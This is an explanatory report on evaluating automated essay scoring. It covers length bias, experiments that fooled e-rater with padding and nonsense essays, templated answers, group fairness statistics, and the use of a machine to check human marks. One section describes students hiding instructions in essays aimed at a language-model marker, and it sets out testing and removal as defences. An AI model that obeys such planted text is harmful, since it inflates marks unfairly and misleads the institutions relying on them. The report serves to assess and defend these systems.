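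Collecting local marks also reduces how much marking the machine can take over. In a module with 150 students, if lecturers marked 100 essays to correct the machine, it would have only 50 left to mark. The school results suggest that fewer might be enough, since correcting with 25 essays gave a QWK of 0.716. A correction based on other essay questions also worked fairly well, with an average QWK of 0.74 on questions it had not used. If that held for coursework, a department could reuse marks from earlier years, as long as its standards and the model stayed the same.

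## Testing what the machine rewards and whether it can be gamed

Length predicts human marks well in ordinary essays, as it did for Rangel and Davalos, because students with more to say tend to write more. A machine that only counted words could therefore pass the usual agreement threshold. Once students found out how it worked, both weak and strong writers would fill as many pages as they could, and its marks would become nearly useless. Evaluators could not have predicted this from the original agreement figure.

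In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) compares features like length to a private library. Shelves full of books suggest that the owner is well read, but anyone can buy books by the foot. An institution therefore needs to know which features affect the machine's scores, and whether students could add those features without writing better.

### Holding human marks constant

*An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) reviews studies in which essay length accounted for about 60% of the variation in e-rater's scores and 85% in those of another engine, IntelliMetric. Neither figure alone shows a flaw in the engine, because length is also one of the strongest predictors of human marks, and a longer essay may contain more content. The institution needs to know whether longer essays get higher machine marks than shorter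 essays of the same quality.

The simplest check is to take essays with the same human mark and see whether the machine gives more to the longer ones. A partial correlation does this for all the essays at once:

partial correlation = (r_mf − r_mh × r_hf) ÷ √[(1 − r_mh²) × (1 − r_hf²)]

Here m is the machine mark, h is the human mark, f is the feature, such as length, and each r is the correlation between two of them. Suppose the machine's marks correlate at 0.75 with both length and human marks, and human marks correlate at 0.60 with length. The partial correlation is 0.57, so the machine seems to reward length far more than people do.

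Much of that 0.57 could come from noise in the human marks. If their reliability is 0.70, even a perfect machine would have a partial correlation of 0.49 with length, because quality still varies when a noisy mark is held constant. To correct for this, the institution divides each correlation that involves the human marks by the square root of their reliability before using the formula. The perfect machine's figure then falls to zero and the example machine's to 0.35, so the example machine still rewards length, but much less than the first calculation indicated.

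The same calculation works for vocabulary range and sentence complexity. According to the University of Cambridge, the AI models that Corsi and colleagues tested were also "oversensitive" to these features. But longer essays might contain good points that the human marker undervalued, so the institution has to change the essays to find out whether a feature itself raises the marks.

### Changing the argument but not the style

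In this kind of experiment, the machine marks an essay and an altered version of it. Human markers also mark both versions, because an alteration might damage the essay more or less than intended. Each marker sees only one version. The table lists some useful alterations and what a sound machine should do in each case.

| Change | What should happen to the mark |
|---|---|
| Make the evidence contradict the claims, in the same style | Falls |
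| Put the same argument in plainer sentences and words | Barely changes, unless the criteria reward style |
| Add padding | Stays the same or falls |
| Repeat paragraphs | Stays the same or falls |
| Submit a fluent essay on another question | Fails, or goes to a person |
| Submit grammatical nonsense | Fails, or goes to a person |

This design doesn't need many essays, because each one serves as its own comparison. If the changes in mark have a standard deviation of 5, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average change to within about one mark. If the scorer is a language model, the institution should also have it mark each original twice, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect.

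Older engines often failed tests of what they rewarded. Barkaoui and Woodworth describe a 2006 study in which McGee rearranged the sentences in essays and changed whether their statements were true, and neither change affected the automated scores. This would be a serious failure in university work, where an essay can be fluent but factually wrong. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* describes a similar concern about language models. After a national assessment on the Battle of Hastings, teachers wanted to know whether the AI noticed false claims or just rewarded fluent writing, even though it had agreed well with human judges overall.

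The number of words changed also matters. ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms and found that e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Testing several amounts would settle this, because fifty substitutions might raise a score that ten leave unchanged.

An institution also can't rely on tests of somebody else's system. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an experiment on three programs for marking short answers. The researchers lengthened answers or added words from the question or general academic vocabulary. The effect on marks varied greatly between programs and was not predictable from how the programs worked.

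Language models need some further tests. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) describes three for models that compare an answer with a correct one: padding the answer, giving several vague answers at once, and giving the right answer first and contradicting it later. The third test would adapt well to essays, since a model swayed by a strong opening might overlook a conclusion that undermines it.

### Experts who tried to trick e-rater

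Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002), in *Stumping E-Rater*, told writing experts, linguists and students how e-rater worked and challenged them to fool it. For each GRE question they received, the writers were to produce one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays, which two trained readers also scored.

The readers' marks correlated with each other at .82, but e-rater's correlated with theirs at only .42 and .37. The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. Of the 30 essays they expected to score too high, 26 did, eight of them by two points or more on a six-point scale. Of the 24 they expected to score too low, only 10 did. Repeating the same paragraphs several times was among the most successful tricks. E-rater also didn't penalize faulty logic or rambling if the essay contained relevant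 words and complex sentences.

Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if it were the only marker in a high-stakes test. ETS later changed the software to flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human markers. This solves the problem of repeated paragraphs, but faulty logic is harder to detect because it can't be counted as easily.

### Perelman's nonsense generator

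Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, attacked e-rater in much the same way. In 2012, TIME reported that he had answered a question about high tuition fees by blaming greedy teaching assistants with private jets, and had received the top score. Two years later he and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay. One of its essays includes the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity".

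It took them four weeks of weekly meetings, and the essays got high scores from all four scoring engines they could access. Perelman then submitted 38 essays to a GRE practice website, where e-rater marked them. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words, just under the 1,000-word limit.

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from high-stakes tests. Most scored 4 or 5, and none triggered e-rater's existing warnings. A newer version of the engine gave lower scores on some tasks, but the researchers accepted that the scores were still much too high.

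They then trained a filter on BABEL essays and real ones, using the features e-rater already measured. It separated them perfectly in a test on 41,260 essays. When they ran it on about 435,000 real test essays, it flagged fewer than 100, and human markers had given all but one of those a 1 or judged them unscorable. A flagged essay would go to another person. The researchers pointed out that, in tests such as the GRE, a large gap between e-rater's score and the human marker's already triggers further human marking.

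Perelman calls the filter a solution in search of a problem. No student can run the generator in an exam hall, but students can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and he doubts the filter would catch this. Cahill and colleagues largely accept that BABEL is an extreme case. They say essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify, though it isn't clear that these would fool the engine as well.

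The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A filter can protect a test from a known trick, and human marking can catch some unknown ones. But the BABEL scores showed that an essay could get a 6 from e-rater without meaning anything, and filtering out such essays doesn't change what the engine measures in the rest. In ordinary essays, long words and clean grammar usually come with ideas, so a 6 doesn't imply that a real student wrote nonsense. However, because gibberish can also score highly, e-rater's mark can't serve as direct evidence of reasoning.

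Cahill and colleagues tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay relate to one another in meaning. On most tasks, nonsense essays generated by BABEL scored well below real ones on this measure. On a task that asked for a summary of two sources, the two groups' scores overlapped considerably, so any cut-off that flagged most of the BABEL essays would also have flagged essays by real students.

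### Essays written by AI

AI can now produce the polish that e-rater measures, and it does so in essays that make sense. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 100 essays each on two GRE questions. Expert GRE markers scored all 2,000 without knowing that any came from AI, and so did e-rater. These are the averages for five of the models:

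| Model that wrote the essays | Human markers | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater's average score was higher than the human markers' for all ten models. Human markers gave the top score to 6.5% of GPT-4o's essays, while e-rater gave it to 31.5%. The gap was widest for Llama 1, which wrote the weakest essays. Human markers gave 78% of them a 2 or less, but e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5.

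Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's essays with GRE essays written by people. GPT-4o made fewer errors of usage and mechanics and used longer words (5.9 letters on average, against 5.1). The researchers conclude that such features are good enough for scoring human essays but not AI essays, which combine almost faultless language with shallow content.

Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, argues on behalf of ETS that the results don't mean e-rater is flawed. ETS built it for essays that people wrote alone, and AI has broken the link between good language and good reasoning. That is a fair account of what went wrong, but the consequence for a university is the same whether the fault lies in the engine or in the assumption behind it, because a student who used AI would get a higher mark than their reasoning justified.

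Hao says the problem mainly affects unsupervised writing, which includes most university coursework. He recommends giving more weight to evidence and argument, and screening for AI writing where the rules forbid it. Detectors trained on a particular model's essays identified them with 91% to 99.7% accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues expect this to fall when students edit the text. The study used models from 2023 and 2024, and today's write much better. Their essays might deserve the high scores more often, so the gap could well have changed. The results also don't show how a language model would mark the same essays. A university could find out by adding AI-written work to its altered essays and having people mark it blind.

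### No More Marking's AI judges

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, has used AI judges since 2025. Each judge sees two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. AI makes about 90% of the judgements, and people make the rest.

In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) look at what the company's judges respond to. Two people choose the same piece about 85% of the time, and an AI judge agrees with a person 82% to 83% of the time. The AI's results correlate from one assessment to the next about as well as human results do. They also show children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected.

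This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out agreement for the wrong reasons. Older children also write longer pieces with fewer errors, so a machine that measured only length and errors might produce a similar curve. Christodoulou's reading of the scripts is more informative. After each assessment, she reviews the best and worst pieces and the largest disagreements between AI and people. She reports that most of the disagreements came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

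She has also tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI and found none that she thinks would work. But this is one expert's view of her own company's product, and she was looking for weaknesses, not running a controlled test. Powers and colleagues, by contrast, recruited 27 people and marked what they wrote. Christodoulou and Wheadon list tests of this kind among their next steps and acknowledge that the AI still has difficulty with unusual responses.

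### Text aimed at the marking model

A prompted language model receives its instructions and the essay as one text, so it may treat a sentence in the essay addressed to the marker as another instruction. A student could leave such a sentence in plain view or hide it in the file where a person wouldn't see it.

Systems trained only to output a mark don't follow instructions in this way. NZQA said in September 2025 that such text did not affect the system marking its writing test, because the system had learned from human marks. That is a good reason to expect less risk, but the system still processes the extra words and they could change the mark, so the claim is worth testing.

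When a reader asked No More Marking about this danger, the company replied that human judges see every script twice and could report anything suspicious. Judges who read carefully could catch visible text, but not text that only the machine can read.

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) examined a wider range of tricks against networks trained to grade short answers. Its countermeasures made the systems significantly harder to fool, especially when several models voted on the mark, and GPT-4 showed promise in recognising manipulated answers. An essay gives a student far more room to hide a trick, so a university shouldn't assume these defences would work as well on coursework.

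The university can test its own system by taking essays that people have already marked, adding different kinds of text addressed to the marker, and comparing the new machine marks with the old ones. It should report the largest reproducible increase as well as the average, since a student needs only one version that works. It can also remove hidden text before marking and send a person any essay that addresses the marker.

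### Writing for the machine

Perelman's larger worry is that machine marking of important tests will distort teaching. He argues that teachers will have students memorise word lists and inflate their prose, and that families who can pay for coaching will gain most. No More Marking makes a similar point about Project Essay Grade, which agreed with the average of a group of human markers better than any one of them did. Students who learn that a machine rewards length still have a reason to write longer essays.

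The best evidence that test takers respond in this way comes from the Pearson Test of English, which people take for study, work and residency. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade in memorised essays with gaps for the topic. Coaching companies and social media influencers promote them as a sure way to get a high score. The template supplies advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and correct grammar, and the candidate adds a few words from the question.

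The researchers, most of them at Pearson, built a detector that compares each essay with known templates and with the question, then measures how much text remains. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With so few essays, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The human labels weren't fully reliable either, since two people agreed on only 77% of essays in a related exercise.

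After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Candidates had switched to new templates, and online forums were warning that the "algorithm had changed". Detections jumped after each update, then declined again. But better detection also made some of the coaching more like ordinary teaching. More videos now told candidates that they had to address the question, fill the templates' gaps with more than single words and check their grammar.

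This is strong evidence that candidates adapt to what they believe a machine rewards, but it isn't evidence that their writing got worse or that schools and universities would teach differently.

Language models could make it easier for students to adapt their coursework to the machine, because they may have access to the same model as the university. Without knowing what it rewards, they could ask it to mark several drafts and submit the one with the highest mark. If the machine's errors varied between equally good drafts with a standard deviation of 3 marks, submitting the highest-marked of ten would gain a student about 4.6 marks on average.

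Human markers also reward formulaic writing. Aull points out that many American teachers learned rules based on eighteenth-century usage preferences, and that human markers tend to undervalue essays in non-standard English even when the content is equivalent. Students were preparing formulas for human markers long before automated scoring was common. Perelman himself cites a batch of Brooklyn College placement essays, described in 1983, that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

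The Brooklyn readers noticed the pattern, which is why Perelman prefers them to a machine. Human markers don't always notice at first, though. Those at Pearson often gave a template the benefit of the doubt until they had seen nearly the same wording several times. Still, a weakness in a shared machine helps every student who learns of it, while a trick that works on one lecturer may fail with the next. If the machine only checks human marks, students gain much less from the trick because they still have to persuade a person.

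A single set of essays is not enough to measure how machine marking affects teaching. For a year, a university could have a machine mark the essays of some seminar groups and lecturers mark the rest, telling students which to expect. It could then set all the students the same essay and have people mark it without knowing which group each student came from.

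## Testing whether the machine treats groups of students alike

Some of the writing habits that a machine rewards are more common in one group of students than in another. If coaching schools in one country teach memorised phrases and the machine gives higher marks for them, candidates from that country will gain. To check for this, an institution has to test whether the machine's marks differ from human marks more for one group than for another when the work is equally good. A gap between the groups' marks doesn't alone show that the machine is unfair, because students have had unequal schooling and human markers often report the same gap.

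### Comparing groups overall and at the same human mark

The usual first step is to calculate the standardised mean difference between machine and human marks for each group. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) describes a version that first rescales the human and machine marks to the same average and spread, so a machine that marks everyone equally harshly shows no difference for any group. Williamson and colleagues call for investigation when a group's difference exceeds 0.10 in either direction, a stricter limit than the 0.15 they allow for all students together.

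Suppose a machine marks 1,000 students. Compared with human marking, 200 of them gain an average of 0.25 of a standard deviation and the other 800 lose an average of 0.0625. The gains (200 × 0.25) and losses (800 × 0.0625) both total 50, so the overall difference is zero. If marks have a standard deviation of 10, the smaller group gains 2.5 marks and the larger loses about 0.6, which shifts the groups 3.1 marks relative to each other. An institution that checked only the overall difference would miss this shift, and so would one that checked only the larger group, whose change is within the limit of 0.10. Institutions should also report the gap between groups, because two groups at +0.09 and −0.09 would both pass despite being 0.18 apart.

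The second step is to compare students who got the same human mark. A regression can do this for everyone at once:

machine mark − human mark = a + b × human mark + c × group

Here "group" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so c is how many more marks the machine gives members than non-members with the same human mark.

The two steps can give contradictory answers. Loukina and colleagues took real human scores from a test of spoken English, where speakers of six languages had each been scored from 1 to 4, and invented several machines to go with them:

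| Invented machine | Difference for German speakers | Difference for Japanese speakers | Effect of language at the same human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score plus some random noise | −0.13 | +0.11 | None found |
| Random scores | −0.78 | +0.63 | None found |
| Prediction from home country and test country | +0.93 | −0.70 | Large |

The first machine had no information about anyone's native language, yet it exceeded the limit for both groups. The cause was compression, which pulls high scores down and low scores up. Human raters had given the top score to 41% of the German speakers' answers and a 1 or a 2 to 63% of the Japanese speakers'. When the researchers compared samples with the same mix of human scores, the differences almost vanished, but German speakers could still have lost marks.

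The random machine shows that the second step is not enough on its own, since its scores were worthless even though it treated everybody with the same human score alike.

Matching on human marks has another weakness, which comes from noise in those marks. If two students both get 65 from a human marker, and one belongs to a group that averages 68 and the other to a group that averages 60, the first student's mark is more likely to be an unlucky one. A perfect machine would therefore tend to give the first student more. If human marks are equally reliable in both groups, the size of this effect is roughly:

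gap at the same human mark = (1 − reliability) × gap between the groups' average true scores

If human marks have a reliability of 0.70 and two groups are half a standard deviation apart, even a perfect machine would show a gap of 0.15 standard deviations between students matched on those marks, and would look biased. Random errors by human markers don't distort the overall difference this way, because they cancel out across a group. An institution should therefore calculate both the overall and the matched difference, and use marks from several people when it matches students.

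### Differences on the GRE

The best-documented case of a machine diverging from human markers for one group is e-rater on the GRE. In Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, the two gave nearly identical averages for most groups, but e-rater gave much higher scores to test takers from mainland China. A later analysis in the same ETS collection, by Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, used essays from 2009 and 2010. These are some of its results for the task that asks for an opinion on an issue, scored out of 6:

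| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White American | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

Human markers scored African American test takers 0.47 of a point below White test takers, and e-rater scored them 0.51 below, so the machine widened the gap only slightly. It changed the result substantially for test takers from mainland China. On the other GRE task, which asks test takers to criticise an argument, e-rater again scored test takers from mainland China too high, though by less in the earlier study. In that study, it also gave African American test takers about 3.1 on this task, against 3.3 from human markers.

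Correlations would not have shown any of this. Across genders and American ethnic groups, e-rater's scores on the issue task correlated more highly with a human rater's scores than two human raters' scores did with each other.

Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that memorised text explains why e-rater scored essays from mainland China higher than human markers did. Coaching schools there encouraged students to learn long, grammatical, all-purpose passages, which human markers had learned to mark down and e-rater could not recognise. Taiwan shares a language with mainland China but had no such gap, which supports this explanation. So does the smaller gap on the argument task, where a prepared passage is harder to fit in. The researchers didn't measure how much of each essay was memorised, so this is still a hypothesis.

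The later study, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), looked at the features e-rater measures. Essays from mainland China were longer than average, with more language errors but higher scores for organisation and vocabulary. Five experts then re-marked 403 of the essays on which e-rater and human markers had disagreed most. The experts seemed to apply rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. Under a rule, serious language errors might cap an essay's score however long it is, but in a sum, length can make up for them. The researchers concluded that e-rater was too lenient on errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content, but they left open whether the fault lay with e-rater, the human markers or both.

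These differences did not directly affect anyone's score, because the GRE used e-rater only to decide whether a second person should mark an essay. Ramineni and Williamson report that the GRE's limits on disagreement between the human and e-rater scores prevented any adverse effect on test takers' scores. If ETS had averaged the two scores instead, the average score for test takers from mainland China on the issue task would have risen by more than 0.2 of a point.

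### Studies of language models

Results for newer systems are mixed. Four of the main studies use the same data, a public collection called PERSUADE. It contains about 25,000 essays by American school students, scored from 1 to 6, with information about the writers' race, gender and language background. These four studies are therefore not independent, and none involves university work.

In 2024, Johnson and Zhang, two ETS researchers, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 of these essays without giving it any marked examples. According to The Hechinger Report, it marked White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 of a point lower than human markers did, and Asian American students about 1.1 lower. Asian American students had the highest human marks, averaging 4.3, and GPT-4o gave the top mark of 6 only three times, while human markers gave it 732 times. Compression could therefore account for much of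 the larger gap for Asian American students, as it did for the German speakers. Comparing students with the same human mark would help to show whether it does.

Earlier systems sometimes erred the other way. The Hechinger Report mentions a 2012 study in which e-rater scored TOEFL essays by students from China, Korea and Taiwan too high. On the GRE's issue task it showed almost no difference for Korea or Taiwan, and on the argument task it scored test takers from Taiwan too low. Even for the same engine, a result on one test or task may not hold for another.

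Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a neural network on PERSUADE and tested it on 10,356 essays. Its scores agreed closely with human marks overall (QWK = .86). Among students with the same human mark, it gave girls 0.06 of a standard deviation more than boys, and Black students 0.07 less than White students. The gaps for English learners and students from poorer families were larger, at 0.10, but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

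Kwako and Ormerod say that the network magnified gaps already present in the human marks, but noise in those marks could produce the same pattern. Two human readers of these essays agree at about .75, and in a large part of the collection Black and White students' average marks are about half a standard deviation apart. By the formula above, even a perfect machine would show a gap of about 0.07 if the human marks were as reliable as an average of two readers, and 0.13 if they were only as reliable as one. The network may still be biased, but this comparison isn't enough to show it.

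Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, found that their trained network scored every racial group too high by nearly the same amount, between 0.146 and 0.178 of a standard deviation. All five groups exceed the 0.10 limit even though the differences between them are small, so it helps to remove any overall tendency to score too high or too low before applying the limit.

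In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark 5,592 PERSUADE essays and, in separate sessions, guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native English speaker. GPT-4o gave no guess about gender for most essays, and gender made little difference to its marking errors. It nearly always gave a guess about native language, and was correct about 82% of the time.

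About 90% of the writers in that sample were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been right more often than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o beat that strategy on only one of the six questions, about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. Kwako and Ormerod's network also carried strong information about English-learner status on that question, but little about any group on the others. Badola and colleagues trained a small network to identify race, and it was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always answering "White".

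Yang and colleagues' main finding is that GPT-4o marked native and non-native speakers less evenly when it had correctly guessed which group a student belonged to. Among those students, its average error was about 0.21 of a mark larger for non-native speakers than for native ones. Among students it had guessed wrongly or not at all, non-native speakers had slightly smaller errors. The model may mark writers differently when it recognises them as non-native. A simpler explanation is that the non-native writers it recognises have more unusual grammar and phrasing, which affect the mark directly. The study can't separate the two explanations. An institution could test the first by having the model mark the same essay several times, with a different statement about the writer's background each time.

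Other studies found little or no bias. Yang and colleagues cite work by Yancey and others in which GPT-4's scoring did not differ significantly by gender or first language. The trained systems in New Zealand and France showed small differences or none. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, so their results, good or bad, are weak evidence about current models.

### When the human marks are biased

All these studies treat human marks as the standard. If human markers give one group three marks too few, a machine that copies them will show no difference and pass, while a machine that marks the group correctly will appear three marks too generous. With a standard deviation of 10 marks, that is a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, three times the limit. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that their network could be fairer than the human markers even though it widened the gaps.

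Because of this objection, an institution whose machine passes can claim only that it adds no measurable bias to existing marking. That is useful to know, but the marks may still be unfair. If the machine fails, someone has to find out whether the machine or the human markers are wrong. Experts re-marked GRE essays to try to settle this, though expert markers may share the biases of ordinary ones.

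Evidence that doesn't come from the same markers is more helpful, and Williamson and colleagues asked for it in their 2012 framework. Barkaoui and Woodworth review several such comparisons. In one, e-rater's scores correlated slightly less strongly than human scores with other signs of writing ability, such as grades in writing courses. In another, on TOEFL, e-rater and human scores correlated about equally well with scores on the reading, listening and speaking sections when students wrote from their own ideas, but e-rater's correlations were consistently lower when students wrote about sources.

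These correlations describe test takers as a whole. To study fairness, an institution would check whether students from different groups who got the same machine mark went on to do equally well, then repeat the analysis with human marks. ETS describes a similar study of GRE scores in general. Women got higher grades in graduate school than their scores predicted, and African American and Asian American students got lower ones, but all the differences were very small.

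Later grades are also an imperfect standard. If the lecturers who award them dislike the same style of writing as the first markers did, the bias will appear in both. Results from exams with little writing avoid this problem but are a weaker measure of the ability to argue in writing. Noise in the marks is again a problem, because when students from different groups get the same unreliable mark, their later results tend to be closer to their own group's average. If several imperfect standards give the same result, the evidence is much stronger than it would be from any one of them.

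### Small groups, disability and dialect

Many groups at a university are too small for the usual test. If machine and human marks correlate at 0.75 and have the same spread, the differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.7. With 30 students, the group's average difference is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.10 takes about 190 students. Five of the six questions that Yang and colleagues used had only 26 to 60 non-native speakers each.

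A test on a group of 30 can therefore find "no significant difference" even when the machine is seriously biased. The institution should publish the range of plausible values along with the average. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* recommends collecting extra work from small groups and examining each group separately. A university could also pool several years of work if the machine and the marking standards had stayed the same. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a statistical method that works better with small samples. Such methods generally pull uncertain estimates towards the pattern in the rest of the data. This prevents false alarms, but it could also hide a real problem that affects only one small group.

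Unequal treatment of disabled students is particularly hard to test for, because their writing may have nothing in common. In Kwako and Ormerod's results, the network scored students with a disability 0.07 of a standard deviation lower than other students with the same human mark. The difference ranged from 0.35 lower to 0.08 higher depending on the question, and the data didn't record the type of disability. Such an average could look acceptable even if the machine penalised dyslexic students heavily, provided it treated other disabled students normally.

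Statistics may never be enough for some of these groups. In a trial of new GRE question types, which did not involve essay scoring, ETS recruited 70 people from six broad disability groups. The researchers decided against significance tests and relied on timings, answers and what participants told them. A university could likewise have specialists compare machine and human marks on individual essays by dyslexic students, or on essays that students had dictated. It also has to apply its existing adjustments to machine marking. If it tells lecturers to overlook a dyslexic student's spelling, a machine that counts spelling errors will still mark the student down for them.

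Dialect is harder still to study, because data sets rarely record it and race is a poor substitute. Human markers are also a doubtful standard here, because they tend to undervalue non-standard English. Names can cause similar problems. In *A Latent Dirichlet Allocation approach to understanding students’ perceptions of Automated Writing*, a student complained that the scoring program MI Write gave a story a low score because of its characters' names. That is one student's impression, but a program that treats unfamiliar names as spelling mistakes would affect some communities far more than others.

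An institution can test how dialect and names affect the machine's marks without relying on human marks. It can have fluent speakers of a dialect rewrite a set of essays without changing the argument, then compare the machine's marks for the two versions. If the criteria cover only reasoning and use of evidence, the marks should stay the same. If the criteria also cover standard English, the institution has to decide how many marks that is worth before it can say whether the machine takes off too many.

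## Giving the machine a role: sole marker, contributor or check

The machine's role determines how much of its error affects students' results and how much human marking the institution has to pay for. On GRE issue essays from mainland China, e-rater's scores were on average almost half a point higher than human markers' scores. This barely affected anyone's result because ETS used e-rater only to check the human score. If e-rater had been the sole marker, test takers in that group would have gained almost half a point on average.

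### Checking a human mark

Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) set out the GRE's check procedure in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument*. It went as follows:

1. A trained person marked the essay on a six-point scale.
2. Software looked for signs that e-rater might misjudge the essay, such as heavy repetition or unusual length, and sent any such essay to a second person.
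3. E-rater marked the rest. If its mark was within half a point of the human one, the human mark stood.
4. If the gap was wider, a second person marked the essay and ETS averaged the two human marks.
5. If those two people differed by more than a point, another person marked it too.

The researchers designed the procedure using more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007 that already had two human marks each. The software had treated anything over 800 words as too long, but many essays between 800 and 1,000 words had earned a 6, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. After adjustment, the warnings in step 2 caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that people had given a zero, while sending only about 1% of all issue essays and 3% of all argument essays to a second person.

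ETS allowed two human markers to differ by a full point, but set a half-point limit for e-rater because at that limit no group's scores shifted enough to cause concern. Ramineni and colleagues expected this limit to send 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to a second human marker. ETS would therefore pay for about 1,410 to 1,470 human readings per 1,000 essays, compared with at least 2,000 if two people marked every essay.

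Quality hardly suffered. The checked scores correlated with other GRE sections and with undergraduate grades about as well as double-marked scores did, with no difference larger than 0.02. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2014), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, report a more direct test on 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. The standard was each person's final score from one sitting, based on at least four human marks. The researchers then tried to predict that score from the other sitting, using different ways of marking:

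| Marking at the other sitting | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person combined with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

At the half-point level, using the machine as a check gave about 70% of the improvement that a second human marker gave. Even two human markers predicted the other score only slightly better than one did, because much of the variation comes from the candidate and the question.

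ETS later examined whether the check would also work on a revised GRE. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) first confirmed that human marking was consistent enough to serve as a basis for automated scoring. They then compared eight versions of e-rater for each type of essay and found that a single general version was a workable alternative to versions built for particular questions. The general version also performed well on essays from spring 2012.

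In the last phase, the researchers deliberately biased e-rater to simulate training it on weaker candidates. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring. This is probably because the biased scores differed from the human scores more often, so more essays got a second human mark, as they would have under all-human scoring. When the machine is used as a check, moderate bias therefore mainly increases the institution's marking costs.

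### What a check catches and what it costs

Suppose a university has 10,000 scripts, and 300 of them have serious errors in their human marks. A machine check flags 80% of these and 6% of the rest:

- 240 of the 300 serious errors go to a second reader.
- So do 582 of the 9,700 sound marks.
- The university needs 822 second readings in total.
- The other 60 serious errors go unnoticed.

Full double marking would need 10,000 second readings. At 20 minutes each, these would take about 3,330 hours, compared with 274 for the check. If the second readers recognised every error they saw, full double marking would also find the 60 errors the check misses, but it would take 153 extra readings to find each one. Re-marking 822 scripts at random would find only about 25 errors, so the check is a better use of the same number of readings.

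Finding an error doesn't necessarily correct it. If an essay deserves 60 and the first marker gave it 43, averaging that with a correct second mark gives 51.5, which is still a class too low. The GRE procedure called for a further mark when two people's scores were far apart, and a university would need a similar rule.

A check this good is also hard to build for coursework. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the best result at Cambridge had an average error of 5.0 marks. If the gaps between machine and human marks follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 6.3 marks. To flag only 6% of sound marks, the university would have to ignore gaps of up to about 12 marks, and the check would catch a human error 80% of the time only if the error was at least about 17 marks. At Manchester Met, where the average error was 8.3 marks, the human error would have to be at least about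 28 marks.

The table uses the Cambridge figure and assumes that each of the 300 serious errors is 17 marks:

| Largest gap allowed | Second readings | Serious errors caught | Serious errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marks | 4,440 | 291 | 9 |
| 8 marks | 2,260 | 277 | 23 |
| 12 marks | 790 | 236 | 64 |
| 16 marks | 280 | 169 | 131 |
| 20 marks | 110 | 95 | 205 |

A tight limit means paying people to re-mark thousands of sound scripts, while a loose one misses most errors. The GRE's half-point limit was expensive, requiring a share of second readings close to that in the top row. Smaller errors are harder to catch at any limit. With a limit of 12 marks, an essay with a 6-mark error would go to a second reader only about one time in six, though an error of that size could easily change the essay's class.

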